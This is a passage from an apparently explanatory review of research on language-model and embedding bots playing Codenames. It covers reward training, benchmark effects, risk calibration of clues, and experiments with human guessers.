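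The reward also ignores the order of the guesses. If the guesser names an opposing word first and then two targets, the spymaster gets full credit for both targets, although in a real game the first guess would have ended the turn. A spymaster trained this way has no reason to prefer clues that lead the guesser to the dangerous word last, even though that order can let the team guess several more targets before its turn ends.

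The boards gave the spymaster only limited practice in deciding whether to take a risk. Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus list words for about 1,000 topics, such as TIDE, WAVE and SALT for "ocean". On three quarters of the boards, all the targets came from one topic and all the opposing words from another. Naming the topic would usually cover every target safely, much as on the easy boards of Hakimov and colleagues, where the models never lost a completed game. On the remaining quarter, at least half of the targets came from the opponents' topic, so the spymaster usually had to leave some out and could have learned from these boards when to do so.

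### What the training improved

Deshpande and colleagues tested the models on ten creativity benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks, none of which was Codenames. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. The smaller models' gains were mainly in mathematics and science. On one set of 30 olympiad problems, the smallest model's correct answers rose from 13 to 17, while the largest model's fell from 24 to 20.

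One of the two benchmarks that resemble Codenames is the Remote Associates Test, in which the model has to find one word that connects three others, like a spymaster with no words to avoid. The largest model solved 93 of 271 problems before training and 95 after. The other two models improved by one and three problems. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

The New York Times puzzle Connections is closer to the problem of avoiding a misleading link. The player must sort 16 words into four groups, and some words seem to fit more than one. After training, the largest model solved 308 of 652 puzzles, down from 331. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, because the trained model reasoned at greater length and broke the one-group-per-word rule 17 times, up from 7. With reasoning turned off, the two versions solved the same number of puzzles. Deshpande and colleagues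 also suggest that the model may have broken rules more often because the training had fewer constraints than the full game. But if each violation caused one failure, the ten extra violations would explain less than half of the 23 additional failures.

There is no direct evidence that the training made the models better or more careful spymasters. The prompt told the spymaster to discard any clue with a plausible link to an opposing word, even under an uncommon meaning. The reward was more permissive and favored including a risky extra target whenever the guess was likely enough to succeed. Training on this reward could have made a model take more risks than the prompt allowed.

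The trained model could also have learned the habits of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the reward treats a clue as safe whenever Gemini follows it. Embedding bots have the same problem in self-play, but it may be less severe here because language models understood other models' clues almost as well as their own. Gains on the creativity benchmarks don't show whether the model learned to predict other guessers, because a model can write better stories without knowing which words a guesser will pick.

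A researcher could test whether the trained spymaster gained general skill or only adapted to Gemini by giving it and the original spymaster the same boards and having several guessers, including Gemini, respond to their clues. If wrong picks fell only with Gemini, the spymaster would have learned its partner's habits. If they fell with every guesser while the number of targets stayed the same, it would have learned to find better clues. A spymaster that only became more cautious would also cause fewer wrong picks with every guesser, but it would aim at fewer words even when a clue for more words was safe. Testing caution about the assassin would require putting the assassin back on the board.

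### Which part of the decision to change

Prompting, self-review and training act on different parts of the spymaster's decision. A prompt that makes a model bolder or more careful mainly changes the number of targets. The self-review experiment fixed that number, so self-review could help only by finding a better clue word. Its safety check is meant to improve the model's predictions about the guesser by having it reconsider what the guesser might pick. Reward training can change both those predictions and the number of targets, but the designers set the penalty for errors through the reward formula.

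Raising the penalty for a loss can hide a spymaster's error in estimating risk without correcting it. The earlier spymaster that estimated a 10% chance of hitting the assassin as 2% would stop giving its clue for three if a developer raised the penalty from 25 turns to more than 38. But it would also refuse the same clue when the chance really was 2%. Better estimates of the guesser's picks would avoid both mistakes.

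A spymaster trained with the reward that Deshpande and colleagues used would learn the wrong trade-off for a race, even if it predicted every guesser perfectly. Developers could separate predicting guesses from choosing clues by asking the language model only how likely the guesser is to pick each word, then letting an ordinary program choose the clue from those probabilities and the score. The program could adjust the penalty for an error every turn, while more training or better prompts improved the predictions.

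## Tests with human guessers

On the board with KNIGHT, BISHOP and the assassin CASTLE, a person who hears "pawn 2" will probably think of chess pieces, and for anyone who calls the rook a castle, CASTLE fits as well as BISHOP. The clue looked fairly safe because it left a wide margin before CASTLE, but that margin is based on how a program relates the words, and a person may relate them quite differently.

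If the guesser is another program, a designer can model it accurately by copying its embedding. This isn't possible with human guessers, whose word associations also differ from person to person.

### Clues for two words

Koyyalagunta and colleagues tested their clues on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They generated 60 boards of 20 words, and each version of their program gave one clue for two targets on every board. The workers, all in the United States, saw the board and the clue and ranked the words that best fitted the clue, naming at least two and at most four.

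Precision is the share of the intended words that people put in the first two places, and recall is the share they put in any of the four places. The table shows both measures for the score with the gradual penalty, with and without DETECT, the extra term for word frequency and dictionary meaning. BabelNet is a network of concepts joined by relations such as "is a kind of", and BERT is a neural network that processes words in context.

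| Source of the similarities | Precision without DETECT | Precision with DETECT | Recall without DETECT | Recall with DETECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelNet | 44% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| BERT | 44% | 61% | 49% | 65% |
| FastText | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| GloVe | 59% | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| GloVe, 10,000 common words | 56% | 63% | 61% | 73% |
| word2vec | 50% | 60% | 58% | 62% |

DETECT helped in every row, but each precision figure is based on only about 120 intended words, and the gain in precision was statistically significant only for BabelNet and BERT. The gains were mostly larger when the programs used Kim and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule instead. With that rule, DETECT raised word2vec's precision from 47% to 65% and BERT's from 30% to 61%. FastText with DETECT and the same rule had the best precision in the study, 67%.

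Even with the best version, people missed a third of the intended words, so they found both targets on somewhere between one third and two thirds of the boards. Embedding bots that followed the same rule never picked a wrong word in self-play. The tests with people were a little harder for the bots, because they had to give a clue for two words even when no clue satisfied the rule, whereas in a game they could have given a clue for just one.

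With DETECT, the workers missed 39% of the intended words in their first two picks, averaged over the six rows, and their third and fourth picks recovered only about one in seven of those. This suggests that people didn't see the connection to most of the missed words at all, although some may have left the last places empty without thinking very hard. If people were noisy versions of the program, a missed word would usually have come just behind the ones they chose. A spymaster that treats a person as a noisy copy of itself will therefore misjudge many clues, however well it sets the noise level.

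These figures don't show how dangerous the clues were. The boards had no assassin, and a worker who missed a target might have picked another word belonging to the same team. The workers also had to keep guessing after the first word, when a doubtful guesser in a real game would stop.

### Whole games with people

Jaramillo and colleagues had ten people play complete single-team games. Each person played two games with each of two bots, one as the clue-giver and one as the guesser. One bot used GPT-2's word embeddings, and the other combined word2vec and GloVe.

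| Bot's role | Bot | Games won | Team's words found per game | Wrong picks per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spymaster for a person | GPT-2 | 6 of 10 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Spymaster for a person | Combined | 4 of 10 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Guesser for a person | GPT-2 | 3 of 10 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Guesser for a person | Combined | 8 of 10 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The combined bot won every game when paired with itself but only four of ten when a person was guessing, a drop far too large to be luck. As spymaster, GPT-2 won two more games than the combined bot, which could easily be chance. As guesser, the combined bot won five more than GPT-2, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14.

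People guessing for the bots made about six wrong picks per game, well above the two to four that language models usually made in self-play. If those picks had been spread randomly over the 17 wrong words, a little over 40% of the games would have ended with the assassin. People lost ten of these 20 games. Jaramillo and colleagues don't report how many of the losses were due to the assassin, but nothing in the totals suggests that the bots' clues kept people away from it.

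They also noticed that a bot could keep repeating a clue that the person had failed to understand.

### How people play with each other

Games played only by people provide a baseline for judging these results. For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) collected the 794 games that later researchers used to train simulated players. The 153 players were strangers who met online and took turns giving clues. In Codenames Duet, the two players cooperate, and each sees a different key with nine words to find, 13 neutral words and three that lose the game at once.

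The clue-givers aimed at 1.24 words per turn on average, fewer than any of the nine language models that Stephenson and colleagues tested in self-play. This caution made sense because the game had three losing words instead of one. Under the adapted rules, play also continued until the pair found all their words or picked a losing one, so extra turns only made the game longer.

The pairs won 199 games and lost 595. Some of the losses may be games that a player abandoned after seven or more turns. If every loss came from guessing a losing word, 7.7% of turns ended that way, or about 2.6% for each of the three losing words. GPT-4o in self-play lost 16% of its games to a single assassin over seven or eight turns, or about 2% per turn. By this rough measure, people weren't clearly better than a 2024 language model at keeping their partner away from a losing word. But their boards were difficult,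 because Shaikh and colleagues used only the 100 most abstract of the game's words with several meanings.

### Knowing the partner's background

Shaikh and colleagues wanted to know whether players' backgrounds affect how they give and read clues. In their example, a guesser might take the clue "slip", meant for FALL and DROP, to mean a piece of paper and pick RECEIPT and CHECK. All players gave their age and country and said whether English was their native language. In 54% of the games, both players also completed surveys on personality, moral values and other topics.

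The researchers then trained several small language models to predict what the players did, with and without this information. The best model reproduced about 24% of the human clues without it and about 27% with the players' moral values. The predicted clues also became more specific. For BOND, the clue changed from "connection" to "james", and for MATCH, from "game" to "cricket". A specific clue is safer with a partner who knows the reference, because fewer other words fit it, but riskier with one who doesn't.

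In the most useful test for judging risk, models predicted whether the guesser would find a given target. On a scale where random answers scored 0.50 and perfect ones would score 1, the best model's score rose from 0.57 to 0.67 when it knew the players' personalities. Knowing only their age, country and native language made the predictions slightly worse. A spymaster that predicted no better than these models would therefore often be wrong about whether a particular clue would work, even with a detailed profile of its partner.

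White and colleagues used the same games to build simulated players. They adjusted GloVe by training it on different groups of players, so that its picks came closer to people's. The table shows how often the simulated guesser chose the same words as the people in each group, none of whom were in the training data.

| People whose picks it had to match | Unadjusted GloVe | Trained on the other groups | Trained on the same group |
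|---|---|---|---|
| High school or associate degree | 49% | 51% | 58% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 56% | 61% |
| Graduate degree | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| United States | 43% | 56% | 61% |
| Under 30 | 41% | 59% | 57% |
| Women | 39% | 57% | 56% |

In most rows, learning from any people helped more than learning from similar people. Sharing a level of education added four to nine percentage points, while sharing an age group or being a woman added nothing. Some of the differences come from only a few guesses. The percentages for education are consistent with groups of 88, 289 and 142 guesses, so the seven-point gain in the first row amounts to six guesses.

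White and colleagues then had simulated players of different education levels play together, with no people involved. A clue-giver that chose among several models of the guesser based on the guesser's picks won more often than one that assumed a single background. Bills and colleagues' spymaster uses its four embeddings in a similar way.

Two of the reported failures involve a clue-giver modelled on graduates and a guesser modelled on people with less education. The clue "chemical", meant for COMPOUND, led the guesser to pick POISON, and "program", meant for CODE, led to DEGREE. Both guesses lost the game, even though each clue was for only one word.

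Neither study shows whether people aim at fewer words when their partner has a different background. The average of 1.24 covers all clue-givers, and White and colleagues fixed the number of target words at one in their simulated games because this led to more wins. A sensible clue-giver would probably aim at fewer words with a stranger from another country, but could also aim at the same number and avoid references the stranger might not know.

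### Playing with a language model

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2024), a language model helped human spymasters instead of replacing them. The researchers watched 54 people in ten groups play three rounds each, then interviewed the groups. The model helped players come up with ideas and narrow them down, but made it harder for teammates to understand each other's thinking.

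That side effect could make clues riskier. If the spymaster passes on a word that the assistant suggested, a guesser who tries to work out what she would mean by it may guess wrong. Sidji and colleagues studied thinking, social relations and the experience of play, so we can't tell from their findings whether the assistant made spymasters bolder or led to more assassin losses.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Comparing Trust in Large Language Models using the game Codenames*, Van Schelven (2026) had 19 Dutch adults each play three games with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the spymaster. The instructions for giving clues were the same in every game, but the model's comments between turns were optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Players had ten words to find. They started with ten points and lost one point for each clue and another for each mistake. The games had no assassin.

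Most of the clues were easy to follow. "Cinderella", for SHOE and BALL, joins two words through a story nearly everyone knows. But the model gave "music 2" for BEAT and JAM when FLUTE was also on the board and wasn't a target. Players found clues like this frustrating because the word that seemed most obvious was wrong. The model had been instructed to avoid clues that pointed to other words, but it only sometimes checked for them in its written reasoning.

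"Music 2" would be a serious mistake if FLUTE were the assassin. In van Schelven's game, a wrong pick only ended the turn and added a one-point penalty, while finding another word could save a point by making a later clue unnecessary. So an extra guess was worth making if it was more likely than not to be right. "Music 2" was still a poor clue by that standard, because many people would pick FLUTE first.

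Van Schelven asked players only to rank the three assistants by usefulness, not to say whether the clues were too bold. Fourteen of the 19 players ranked the neutral assistant first. Since all three gave clues under the same instructions, the players were probably responding mainly to the tone of the comments. Asking people how good a spymaster was may therefore be a misleading way to measure risk calibration, because a model could seem more sensible simply by sounding calmer.

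There appears to be no published experiment that measures how often people pick the assassin after a current language model's clues.

### From other programs to people

Without such an experiment, the best available evidence comes from games between language models, and it is more encouraging than the evidence from embedding bots. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that language models can play with a wider range of teammates than the older bots can. Pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself raised assassin losses only from 15% to 17%. A language model spymaster's performance will therefore probably also drop less than an embedding bot's when a person takes over as guesser.

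However, the four models in those games were trained on similar text. Suppose all four connect a clue with its target, but most people would pick the assassin. The clue would still succeed in all 16 pairings. Games between different models reveal a mistake only when the models disagree about the clue, so the rise of two percentage points may be much larger with human guessers.

*Strategy and structure in Codenames* compares GPT-4's play with people's and finds that both rely on judging how closely pairs of words are related, but that their play differs because of what underlies those judgements. A model like this could have a sensible method for weighing a clue's dangers and still get them wrong because it is wrong about which words people connect. White and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a language model from 2023, was generally worse at matching people's guesses than the version of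 GloVe they had trained on human picks. Newer models may well be closer to people, but winning more games against other models doesn't establish that.

The type of mistake seems to carry over from games between language models to games with human guessers better than the loss rate does. "Music 2" resembles clues from the games between models in which the spymaster linked its targets well but overlooked another word that fitted just as well. Such a clue can mislead both people and programs. Clues that only people would misread are harder to find, because they count as successes in games between programs.

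An experiment with human guessers would also need human spymasters on the same boards. The pairs in the Duet games lost often even though they aimed at little more than one word per turn, so a high loss rate with a language model as spymaster might be due as much to the boards as to the model.
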